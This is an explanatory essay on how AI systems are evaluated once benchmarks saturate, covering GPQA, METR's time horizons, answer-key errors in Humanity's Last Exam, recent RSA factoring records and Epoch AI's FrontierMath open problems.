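# Testing AI on tasks humans cannot perform, and judging capability claims one cannot check

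## Why AI is now tested on tasks that people cannot do

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure and compare AI systems. For most of the field's history, experts wrote questions they could answer themselves, so they could tell whether a machine was right. The strongest systems of 2026 answer nearly everything correctly on many of these tests, and they also solve problems that no person has solved. Researchers have therefore begun to build tests from tasks that people cannot do, for which nobody knows the answer in advance. Scoring these tests requires something other than an expert's knowledge, and people who hear about the results have to decide how far to believe them.

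### How an ordinary benchmark works

Suppose a bank wants to know how well an AI model spots fraudulent payments. Huyen describes the standard procedure in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*. Fraud analysts label each transaction in a batch, the model makes predictions on the same batch, and a program counts how often the two agree. The analysts' labels are the answer key, which is the set of answers a grader marks responses against. The verifier is whatever decides that a response is acceptable, whether that is a program, a person or a procedure. Here the verifier only has to compare two labels, because the experts have already done the harder work of judging the transactions.

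An answer key can differ from the ground truth, which is the correct answer whether or not anyone knows it. If analysts missed a fraudulent payment, the key lists it as honest, and a model that catches the fraud loses a mark. This hardly matters while the experts are much better than the model. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines a later stage, when an AI system finds a cancer on a scan in which no doctor can see one. Scoring against the doctors' labels counts this correct finding as an error, so the system will appear worse than the doctors unless someone checks a year later which patients fell ill.

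A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Sixty per cent could be excellent on one test and poor on another, so designers usually give the same tasks to people and report those people's scores as a human baseline.

### GPQA, and how tests fill up

GPQA ("Google-proof Q&A") is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs scored 65%, and skilled people from outside the field scored only 34% even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page kept by a company that tests AI models. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25%. The two human baselines gave models' scores a meaning, since a score of 34% matched skilled non-experts with web access and 65% matched specialists.

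The baselines are much less informative about a model that scores 95%. Most testers run the hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed three models from three companies at 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. The gap between first and third is 0.75 percentage points, or about one and a half questions. If one treats the 198 questions as a sample from a larger stock of similar ones, chance in which questions were drawn moves a score near 95% by roughly one and a half percentage points, twice that gap. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis lists a slightly higher top score, 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The score doesn't show whether the last few points are failures of the model or errors in the answer key.

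Other tests also became too easy for AI, some of them much faster. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, had to be replaced after a year, according to Huyen. MATH, a set of competition problems released in 2021, lasted until December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 achieved an almost perfect score, according to *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026). xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, as soon as the new problems appeared.

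*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found nearly half of them saturated, the older ones more often. It found no benefit from keeping questions private, even though a model cannot memorise questions that were never public. Benchmarks put together by experts resisted saturation better, which suggests that difficulty protects a test more than secrecy does, but sufficiently difficult questions are running short. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025 as "legacy evaluations", along with the original version of Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions from 2025.

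### What a new test has to give up

*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a May essay from the research group Epoch AI, treats these developments as the end of a standard way of designing reasoning tests. The classic tests used only text and had answers that were easy to grade. An expert could do each task within several hours, and experts did better than machines. Epoch AI advises that a new benchmark must give up at least one of these four features.

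The easiest way to make a test harder for AI is to use tasks that aren't purely text. Epoch AI's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labelled the parts, gave models the manual, and asked them to find the step at which each part is first used. The best models scored around 40% on a job that people seem able to do in well under half an hour. Another option is to set longer tasks, such as playing many games of Magic: the Gathering in a row or writing a C compiler as good as the ones programmers already use. But models may soon do well on long tasks too. On one test of keeping track of a very long text, earlier models had stayed below 40% before Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%.

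A test designer can also choose tasks whose answers are hard to grade and have the judges of an existing institution grade them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for the human contestants. Epoch AI would like the same to be done with conference prizes and law review articles.

All three changes still leave a person who can either do the task or judge it, but giving up expert superiority does not. The designer then poses a problem that people have tried and failed to solve, or an optimisation task with no natural ceiling, such as making a numerical program run as fast as possible. An optimisation task may well have a human baseline, but a system can pass it and keep improving. Epoch AI points out that such tests can still be easy to grade. The difference between three abilities explains how an answer that nobody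 could have given can be easy to mark.

### Performing, checking and understanding

Performing a task means producing an acceptable answer. Checking a result means establishing that a given answer is acceptable. Understanding it means knowing why it holds, well enough to explain it or to notice where it would stop holding. A person can easily do one of these without another, though people often confuse them because a good teacher can do all three. A programmer who asks a model to speed up some code can check the result by timing the old and new versions and comparing their outputs, even with no idea what the model did. Many students understand a proof that they could never have found.

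Checking an answer is easier than producing it when only the producer has to search. A person solving a hard sudoku may try and abandon dozens of possibilities, but someone else can check the 27 rows, columns and boxes of the finished grid in a couple of minutes. The finished grid is a certificate, an answer whose correctness is easy to check. The check doesn't depend on who or what filled in the grid, so it would work just as well for a puzzle that no one had managed to solve.

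A small change in the question can make an answer much harder to check. If someone claims that a certain route takes a delivery van to all two hundred of its stops in under 1,000 kilometres, a checker only has to add up the distances. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the checker has to rule out an enormous number of alternatives or find an argument that does so. Huyen gives the everyday example of a fluent book summary. To judge whether it is accurate, one may have to read the book, which is most of the work the summary was meant to save. Even running code is only a partial check. If a function for the greatest common divisor returns 5 for 15 and 20, it is correct for that pair but could still be wrong for others.

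Manheim raises a worse case from medicine, in which an AI system prescribes a treatment that doctors would advise against but that works better. A doctor who checks the advice by professional judgement will reject it. The check is then worse than useless, because it relies on knowledge that the system has surpassed.

A reader who cannot check a whole answer may still be able to check part of it. Marro and colleagues contrast certifying a 50-page proof with deciding whether one disputed step follows from the step before. A specific, checkable demonstration that an answer is wrong, such as a counterexample to a lemma, is a witness of error. A confirmed witness means that the answer is wrong, but failure to find one means only that the answer has survived scrutiny, not that it is right.

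There is some evidence that finding faults in an answer is easier than producing a correct one. Marro and colleagues had eight models answer one another's mathematical questions and criticise the answers. Depending on the model, between 16% and 99% of the answers were correct, while the models' criticisms agreed with the reference verdict 88% to 96% of the time. A ninth model, GPT-5.4, supplied that verdict, so any mistakes it made affect these figures. The results also concern only mathematics, where an error can usually be traced to a particular step. In chess, by contrast, Huyen remarks that the result of a game is easier to assess than the strength of a single move, because whether a move was good or bad may only become clear much later.

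### When experts can no longer set the paper

Marro and colleagues use the name "post-comprehension regime" for the situation in which ordinary benchmarking stops registering significant progress in the best models. They give four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- People cannot reliably write questions that are hard enough to tell the best models apart.
- Ground truth is unavailable. A model may offer a reference answer, but people have no practical way to verify it, so there is no trustworthy answer key.
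- People cannot judge an answer as a whole, for example because it is a long argument that no reader can follow from end to end.
- Labels of difficulty lose their meaning, since people cannot tell a question that is really hard from one that is ambiguous or badly posed.

The last condition is easy to underrate. When every model fails a question, the question may be difficult or it may be broken. An expert who can solve the problem can tell which, but without one the two cases look identical in the results. Software that checks proofs or runs code helps with the middle two conditions, but Marro and colleagues note that somebody still has to check that the input matches what was intended.

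How much of this has already happened is open to dispute. Marro and colleagues write that people can no longer reliably produce challenging questions with verified answers. Epoch AI holds that one person can still make an interesting benchmark in a week, provided the tasks involve pictures, as the furniture test did. Both claims can be true if the first is about text-only problems in fields like mathematics, where Marro and colleagues take their examples and where people first lost the ability to reliably write hard enough questions.

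### Hours of human work as a yardstick

A different escape from saturation is to stop counting percentages and ask how long a task takes a person. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this with a measure it calls the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, six times each. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

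$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $p(t)$ the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, and $\beta$ the steepness of the curve. At $t=h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. A horizon of two hours means even odds on tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the agent works for two hours (it is usually several times faster), and the person in question is more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project.

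METR introduced the measure in March 2025, with figures for models going back to 2019, and within a year its tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

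METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 has a wide range because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite, as the newsletter Understanding AI explained in April. To find the point where an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly fails. David Rein of METR, also the first author of GPQA, urged readers to take the warnings about noise literally. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026 and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure above 16 hours.

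The natural remedy is to add longer tasks, but these need human completion times, which are hard to obtain. Long tasks are few, and Cotra says that their human times are more often guessed than measured. For some tasks, no human attempt succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in November, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimated speed of progress is therefore more reliable than the time horizon of any one model, though ErnestScribbler cautions that the doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

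Multiplying the human time for a task by ten does not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how difficulty for AI changes with human time, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Choices in the analysis also matter more as AI systems solve more of the tasks in the suite. In a March 2026 note, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

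Very long time horizons are hard to interpret. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves other people. It is therefore not possible to say with any confidence what a model with a three-year horizon could do.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities models need for AI research are growing fast and becoming more difficult to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and others that are more open-ended. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's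 staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Human judges are still better than models at this kind of work and can still grade it, but the grading is slow and depends on their opinion.

### Two problems

The designer of a test beyond human ability can't rely on an expert who knows the answers, so the answers have to be judged another way. A program might check them, a later event might confirm or refute them, or a rival model might search them for mistakes. None of these establishes quite what an answer key was supposed to. A program checks the condition someone wrote into it, which may not be the one that mattered, and a rival model that finds no mistake may have missed one. The designer therefore has to explain what passing the test shows, as well as report how many systems passed.

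When AI is tested on tasks that people cannot do, the public has more difficulty knowing which results to trust. Non-specialists could not mark GPQA answers themselves, but thousands of scientists could, and a company that misreported its results risked an objection from one of them. That protection weakens when a capability claim, the assertion that a system can do a certain kind of task, concerns something no scientist can do. Specialists may need months to examine the result or may be able to examine only part of it, and the developer may not let them use the model. Non-specialists then have to judge the claim by who is making it, what they stand to gain, which outsiders have examined it, and exactly what those outsiders were able to examine.

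## Humanity's Last Exam: when the experts' answer key is wrong

Humanity's Last Exam was meant to keep the ordinary kind of benchmark useful by collecting the hardest questions experts could write. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models, released it in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, most often mathematics, and each has a single short answer. Experts supply the answer key, as they did for GPQA. But many of the questions are so specialised that hardly anyone except the writer can tell whether the key is right, and the key is wrong for a substantial minority of them.

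### How the makers chose the questions

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that nearly 1,000 people in 50 countries contributed questions, most of them researchers, professors or holders of graduate degrees. The makers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Contributors could also become co-authors of the paper. They submitted each question with an answer and a rationale, a worked explanation of why the answer is correct.

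Before any person reviewed a question, a program put it to several of the best AI models of late 2024, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and compared their responses with the contributor's answer. A question that called for a written response passed only if no model matched that answer, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model did, since it might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

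Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated these questions and suggested improvements, and the organisers made the final selection with the help of further reviewers. Reviewers did not have to verify the full rationale for an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. A limit like this was hard to avoid with 13,000 questions, many of which would take a specialist hours to solve. Five minutes is enough to see whether a question is clear and its explanation plausible, but often too little to find a wrong sign in a long calculation. In those cases the organisers trusted the answer given by the contributor, who might win a prize for it.

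### Why the filter concentrates errors

The program that tried the questions on AI models couldn't distinguish hard questions from ones with wrong answer keys. In both cases, the models' answers differed from the key, so the question went forward.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong answer keys. The models correctly answer 80% of the 950 sound questions, so the filter removes 760 of these and keeps 190. Nearly all 50 faulty questions survive, because a model disagrees with a wrong key whether it answers correctly or makes a different mistake. The filtered set has about 240 questions, and filtering alone has raised the share of faulty keys from 5% to about 21%.

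If $e$ is the share of faulty keys among the submissions and $a$ is the models' accuracy on sound questions, the share after filtering is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)(1-a)}$$

as long as the models never happen to give the same wrong answer as the key. Better models make the problem worse. If they could answer 95% of the sound questions, only 47 or 48 of those would remain beside the 50 faulty ones, and more than half of the exam would have wrong keys. Human review after the filter can undo the damage, but it has to be thorough. To bring the share in the first example back down to 5%, reviewers would have to catch 40 of the 50 faulty questions without rejecting any sound ones.

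Contributors could also keep revising a question until every model failed. The rewording may have made the question harder or may have made it ambiguous, and the filter accepts either. After the release, the makers ran models with web search, examined the questions that these models could answer only by searching, and removed those that were too easy to look up. According to Scale Labs, questions from a backup pool replaced some of those removed. This made the exam a better test of knowledge, but it also removed questions whose answer keys were easy to confirm.

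### How many of the answers are wrong

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in July 2025. It checked the answers against published research, using AI analysis and human reviewers. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released 149 chemistry and biology questions it had vetted.

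The exam's makers had already run their own audits. They recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student's answer differed from the key, the student, the question's writer and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The makers then removed or revised other questions with similar faults and repeated the exercise on a fresh sample of 200. Phan and colleagues put the remaining rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a sample of that size.

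In response to FutureHouse, the exam's makers, Phan and colleagues, had several experts recheck questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. If they had counted a question as disputed whenever a single expert dissented, the rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. They argue that one dissenter isn't enough, because in several cases another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer key. This is a good reason to prefer the lower figure. But discussion can also hide errors, particularly when the question's writer takes part, since the others may defer to the person who knows the subject best.

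The makers also defend questions based on contributors' own research experience. A literature search may not confirm the answers to these questions. Some are no doubt correct, but a reader who has only the contributor's word can't tell unpublished know-how from a mistake.

In February 2026, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger check, covering all 2,500 questions, done at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen AI models. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and rationale, and several AI models each attempted the question eight times. Alibaba's reviewers then decided which questions to keep unchanged, and only 668 passed. Two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs for the rest. The reviewers settled on corrected versions of 1,143 and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

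These numbers do not mean that three-quarters of the answers were wrong, because the reviewers also revised questions for a gap in the rationale, which doesn't affect anyone's score, or for faulty notation. Many of the uncertain questions were in engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers often could not determine whether the answer was right. They usually could in mathematics and in biology and medicine. Among the questions that failed the first check in those fields, they judged between 36% and 39% of the answers to be wrong.

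Some of the mistakes are obvious once someone points them out. One answer key attributed a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements, to damage in the reticular formation, although the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain. Another gave a formula for the dimension of a space in algebraic geometry, but calculating the dimension for small values of $n$ showed that the formula was wrong. The correct formula is $n(n+1)/2$.

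### What a wrong key does to a score

Let $w$ be the share of questions with wrong keys. A system answers a share $a$ of the sound questions correctly, and on a share $m$ of the faulty ones it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its score is

$$(1-w)\,a+w\,m$$

If 15% of the keys are wrong, a system that is always right scores 85%. To score 100%, a system would have to repeat every one of the writers' mistakes. Wrong keys can also put a weaker system ahead of a stronger one. A system that correctly answers 90% of the questions with correct keys and never matches a wrong key scores 76.5%, while one that correctly answers 86% of them but matches 30% of the wrong keys scores 77.6%.

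A system could give the same wrong answer as the key because it learned from the same outdated textbook as the question's writer, or because it saw the key during training, since the questions and answers are public. If a score is well above what a system would get by answering every question correctly, memorisation or shared mistakes explain it better than ability does.

Zhai and colleagues measured the effect by testing eight models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections. They reported results for seven, and the table below shows five of these, in per cent. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer the reviewers changed.

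| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

On the changed questions, GPT-5.2 moves from third place to first. On the full exam, the order stays the same, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinks from 7 points to 5. DeepSeek gains the most, so the original key had understated its ability more than the others'. The paper's text and table differ by up to a point on some of these gains, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

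We can also use the table to estimate roughly how much of the exam the reviewers changed. A model's gain on the whole exam comes only from the changed questions, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on those questions gives their share of the exam. For five of the seven models, the result is 26%. About a quarter of the text questions therefore had a fault in the wording or the answer that Alibaba's reviewers thought worth correcting. Some of these faults were notation errors that may not have affected any model's score.

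### Whether AI models can fairly help to repair the key

AI models took part in both Alibaba's repair work and the test that followed. In the second stage, a model received the question, the existing answer and rationale, and earlier models' responses, and proposed a correction. Under a further prompt, a model chose one of three candidate corrections or rejected them all. Human specialists made the final decision, and Zhai and colleagues state that they do not treat agreement among models as proof. They describe the models only as "frontier" solvers, so some that helped correct the key may also have been scored on it.

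Alibaba also had an interest in the outcome because it was scoring two of its own models, Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.5-Plus. The results table omits Qwen3.5-Plus, but the figures for Qwen3-Max show no favouritism. Its score on the changed questions rose by 34 points, the median gain among the seven models listed, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI gained the most. A bias towards AI models in general would be harder to detect, since it would raise every score and barely change the ranking.

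Such a bias can arise unintentionally. Auditors naturally look hardest at questions that strong models get wrong, and changing the key to match the models' answers raises their scores. When the models make the same mistake as the key, auditors overlook the question. The rise of 30 to 40 points on the changed questions cannot prove that the corrections are right, because moving the key towards the models' answers would raise the scores even if those answers were wrong.

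One of the published corrections shows the difficulty. The question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose the next words and a "target" model accept or reject them. The task is to say what share of the proposals should be accepted when the same model plays both parts. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because the two roles use different routines on the graphics chip and rounding makes their results differ a little. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly all of them because the two probabilities are equal in theory. They are right about the algorithm, but the question described a sanity check of the kind an engineer runs on a real machine, and there the original answer may be better. The writer may have been testing the sort of practical experience that the exam's makers wanted to include, and the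 correction replaced the practical answer with the textbook one, which a language model is more likely to give.

The formula from algebraic geometry raises no such worry, because anyone with the right training can calculate the small cases, whether a person or a model suggested doing so. Models can therefore fairly help by finding suspicious questions and giving reasons that people can check. Unusually low confidence may also be a sign of a badly posed question, since the models' average confidence in their answers rose by between 2 and 11 percentage points when the reviewers repaired badly worded questions.

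Settling a disputed answer by a majority vote of models is much harder to defend, particularly if those models or closely related ones will be tested on the exam. An audit would also be fairer if it included a random sample of the questions that models appear to get right, and if the specialists didn't know which answer came from the key and which from a model.

### What a high score shows

When the exam came out, Scale AI reported that the models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. In Phan and colleagues' paper, the best score on the full set was o1's 8%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of independent results, listed Claude Fable 5 first in August 2026, with 55.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, so part of the latest increase may come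 from the test conditions.

The rise in scores is real, but the starting point was artificially low. The makers built the exam from questions that o1 and a few other models had just failed, so o1 scored above zero mainly because its answers vary between attempts and it can guess at multiple choice. A new model of the same ability that wasn't used in the filtering would probably have scored higher.

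It's also unclear how much higher scores on the original exam can go. If every disputed answer in the makers' 15.4% is wrong, a system that is always right would score about 85%. If each of Alibaba's changes altered the answer that earns the mark, that system would score about 74%, which is what Fable 5.2 scored. Both figures are rough, and neither accounts for models whose answers happen to match a wrong key. But they suggest that Fable 5.2 may have lost more marks to faulty keys than to its own mistakes.

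Small differences between leading models therefore mean very little. In August, two settings of a single model, Claude Opus 5, ranked second and third on Artificial Analysis' list, at 54.9% and 54.4%. First place was 1.1 points ahead of third, or fewer than 30 of the 2,500 questions, while the makers' own estimate implies that experts disagree about some 385.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as half reasoning and half knowledge. Models answer without tools, and another AI model decides whether each response is equivalent to the key, so any mistake left in the key affects the scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. That score can't be compared with one on the original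 exam to measure progress, because the questions differ. Removing questions that experts dispute also risks removing some whose answers are correct but that few experts can confirm, and those may be among the hardest.

A system that scores around 70% gives the specialists' answer to most of a very wide range of difficult questions. No single person could do that across so many fields, although a specialist might do better within one of them. A reader can't tell from the score whether the system is right where it disagrees with the key, and at this level those are the cases that would show whether it knows more than the people who wrote the exam. Phan and colleagues add that even a high score would show expert performance only on closed questions with verifiable answers, and would not by itself mean that a system can do research. A researcher has to decide which question to ask, often without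 knowing whether it has an answer.

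## Unsolved problems whose answers a program can check: from RSA numbers to FrontierMath

To factor 8051 by hand, one can divide it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd is 83, which gives 83 × 97 = 8051. Someone given the two factors can check them with one multiplication. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop multiplies two 135-digit numbers in far less than a second, but recovering a pair of that size from their product recently took the equivalent of thirty years of computing on one processor.

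A test designer can use this gap to set a problem that nobody has solved. The test needs a program that can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, but it doesn't need an answer key, so it avoids the kind of expert mistakes found in Humanity's Last Exam.

### The RSA numbers

An RSA number is the product of two large secret primes. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* traces these numbers to the company RSA Security, which published a list in 1991 and offered cash to anyone who could factor one. RSA encryption is safe only while nobody can factor numbers of the size it uses, and the contest showed how large they had to be. The contest ended well over a decade ago, but people kept trying to factor the remaining numbers. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 250 digits, after several months on tens of thousands of computers.

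On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number followed by the words "divides RSA-260". Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, factored RSA-896, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Some RSA numbers are named for their length in decimal digits and others for their length in bits. RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 digits, so it is only ten digits longer than RSA-260.

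*RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the number and both factors in full, and a reader can do part of the check on paper. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, so the full product must end in 391, and RSA-896 does. The factors begin with 6366067 and 6472181, and 6.366067 × 6.472181 is about 41.20234. RSA-896 begins with 4120234. Somebody could fake a pair of numbers whose product matches at both ends, but a line of code can check all 270 digits.

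The multiplication would prove nothing if Weis had picked the number himself, because anyone can multiply two large primes and then claim to have factored the result. RSA Security chose the challenge numbers and kept the primes secret, and its contest ended long before Claude existed. The only remaining way to cheat would be to obtain the original primes.

Checking that factors are correct doesn't show how someone found them. Lu's factors were right, but nearly everything reported about the method in the first week after Lu's post was wrong. Lu credited "good old paper and pencil". Scientific American wrote that the feat had seemingly involved no AI and supposed that Lu had tried primes at random, which is impossible because there are about 10¹²⁷ primes with 130 digits. Lu's own technical account came out on 9 September. According to *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU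 a AI agenti*, a summary by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, Lu had used the general number field sieve, the standard algorithm for numbers this large. It ran on graphics processors (GPUs) and took the equivalent of 4,900 days on a single GPU, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Cognition's AI agents had helped to write and tune the code.

The same gap affects what RSA-896 shows about Claude. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the computation then took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. A known algorithm found the factors, and Claude's part was engineering. That work may have been difficult and valuable, but multiplying the factors provides no evidence of it. Readers have to rely on Weis, who works for the company that sells Claude, for an account of what Claude did. The result also doesn't bring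 the keys in everyday use within reach. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a site that monitors such records, estimates that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

The remaining RSA numbers are unsolved mainly because nobody has spent enough on computing. To learn whether AI systems can do mathematics that people cannot, a tester needs problems that seem to require a new idea. Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 such problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, in early 2026. Professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve each of them, and each came with a program to check proposed solutions.

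The pilot's announcement, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, explains that the problems came out of the contributors' own research. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam had kept the questions that models got wrong. Epoch AI did not select for difficulty to AI at all and asked only for results that mathematicians wanted to have. Contributors rated the significance of a solution on four levels, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines:

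- Moderately interesting: at least two independent teams have worked on the problem, which is at least ten years old, but no large research programme depends on it.
- Solid result: a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical work were of this standard.
- Major advance: a typical number theorist, say, would take the time to understand the outline of a solution in number theory.
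- Breakthrough: most mathematicians would want to hear about it, whatever their field.

Contributors also estimated how many mathematicians had seriously attempted the problem, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They then guessed how long the person best suited to the problem would have to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of solving it, and their answers ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. This resembles METR's 50% time horizon, except that METR times people who finish its tasks, and nobody had solved these problems. The contributors warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

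### How a program checks an answer nobody knows

Some of the verifiers test a concrete object. One pilot problem, rated a major advance, asks for a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23. The Galois group is the set of rearrangements of the polynomial's roots that preserve every equation with rational coefficients that the roots satisfy. Twenty-three roots have about 2.6 × 10²² rearrangements, and for most polynomials of that degree all of them belong to the group. M23 contains just 10,200,960, so a polynomial with that group has a very rare kind of symmetry. Mathematicians expected one to exist but could not find it, even with large computer searches. Software can quickly check whether a candidate has the right group.

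Other problems require a construction that works for every positive integer. No program can test infinitely many cases, so the AI system has to supply an algorithm, which the verifier runs on integers that have no known construction and are too large for blind search. One such problem concerns "books", which are sets of triangles sharing an edge, like pages on a spine. For any $n$, the algorithm has to build a network of $4n-2$ points that contains no book of a certain size among its linked points and no slightly larger book among its unlinked points. The verifier only has to count triangles to check the network. An algorithm that passes could still fail for some untested $n$, so passing is strong evidence of a general solution but not proof.

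Epoch AI deliberately allows checks of this kind and gives an example close to RSA. A verifier can ask for the factors of numbers above a certain size within a time limit that known methods are not believed able to meet, though it cannot confirm that someone has discovered a fundamentally better way of factoring. The limit would exclude what Lu and Weis did, because they ran a known method on many processors.

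A verifier can confirm that an object has the required property, but not that no such object exists. Some of the problems may therefore have no solution, or only one too large for the verifier to handle. For the pilot, Epoch AI wanted each contributor to believe their problem had at least an 80% chance of being solvable as stated, but mathematicians were often unsure where between 50% and 80% a problem fell. Epoch AI expanded the set to 50 problems in July. It now thinks at least 10% are very likely unsolvable and hopes the share is below 40%.

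Epoch AI retires a problem once anyone solves it, because later systems could look up the published solution. A system released in December therefore faces a different list from one released in July, presumably without the easiest problems, and could have a lower success rate without being weaker. For this reason, Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores. Open Problems can show that AI has solved a problem of a certain significance, but it isn't designed to rank systems.

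In the first attempts, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve "warm-ups", variants with known solutions, such as finding a polynomial for the related group M22, but they did poorly on the real problems. They tended to try brute-force optimisation where an idea was needed, and sometimes they identified a problem as open and gave up.

### Which problems have fallen, and to whom

The first open problem on FrontierMath that an AI system solved was a conjecture about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson had published the conjecture in 2019, and Brian had rated it moderately interesting. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the solution from a model, and reports that Brian planned to write it up for a journal.

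At the end of July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough. In March it had dropped another problem, whose page includes an AI-generated solution, because it judged that no solution would be publishable by itself. Both judgements may be right, but almost any problem looks easier once someone has solved it, and Epoch AI had collected the ratings in advance so that nobody could change the standard after a success. Keeping the original rating and adding the later assessment beside it would have served that purpose better.

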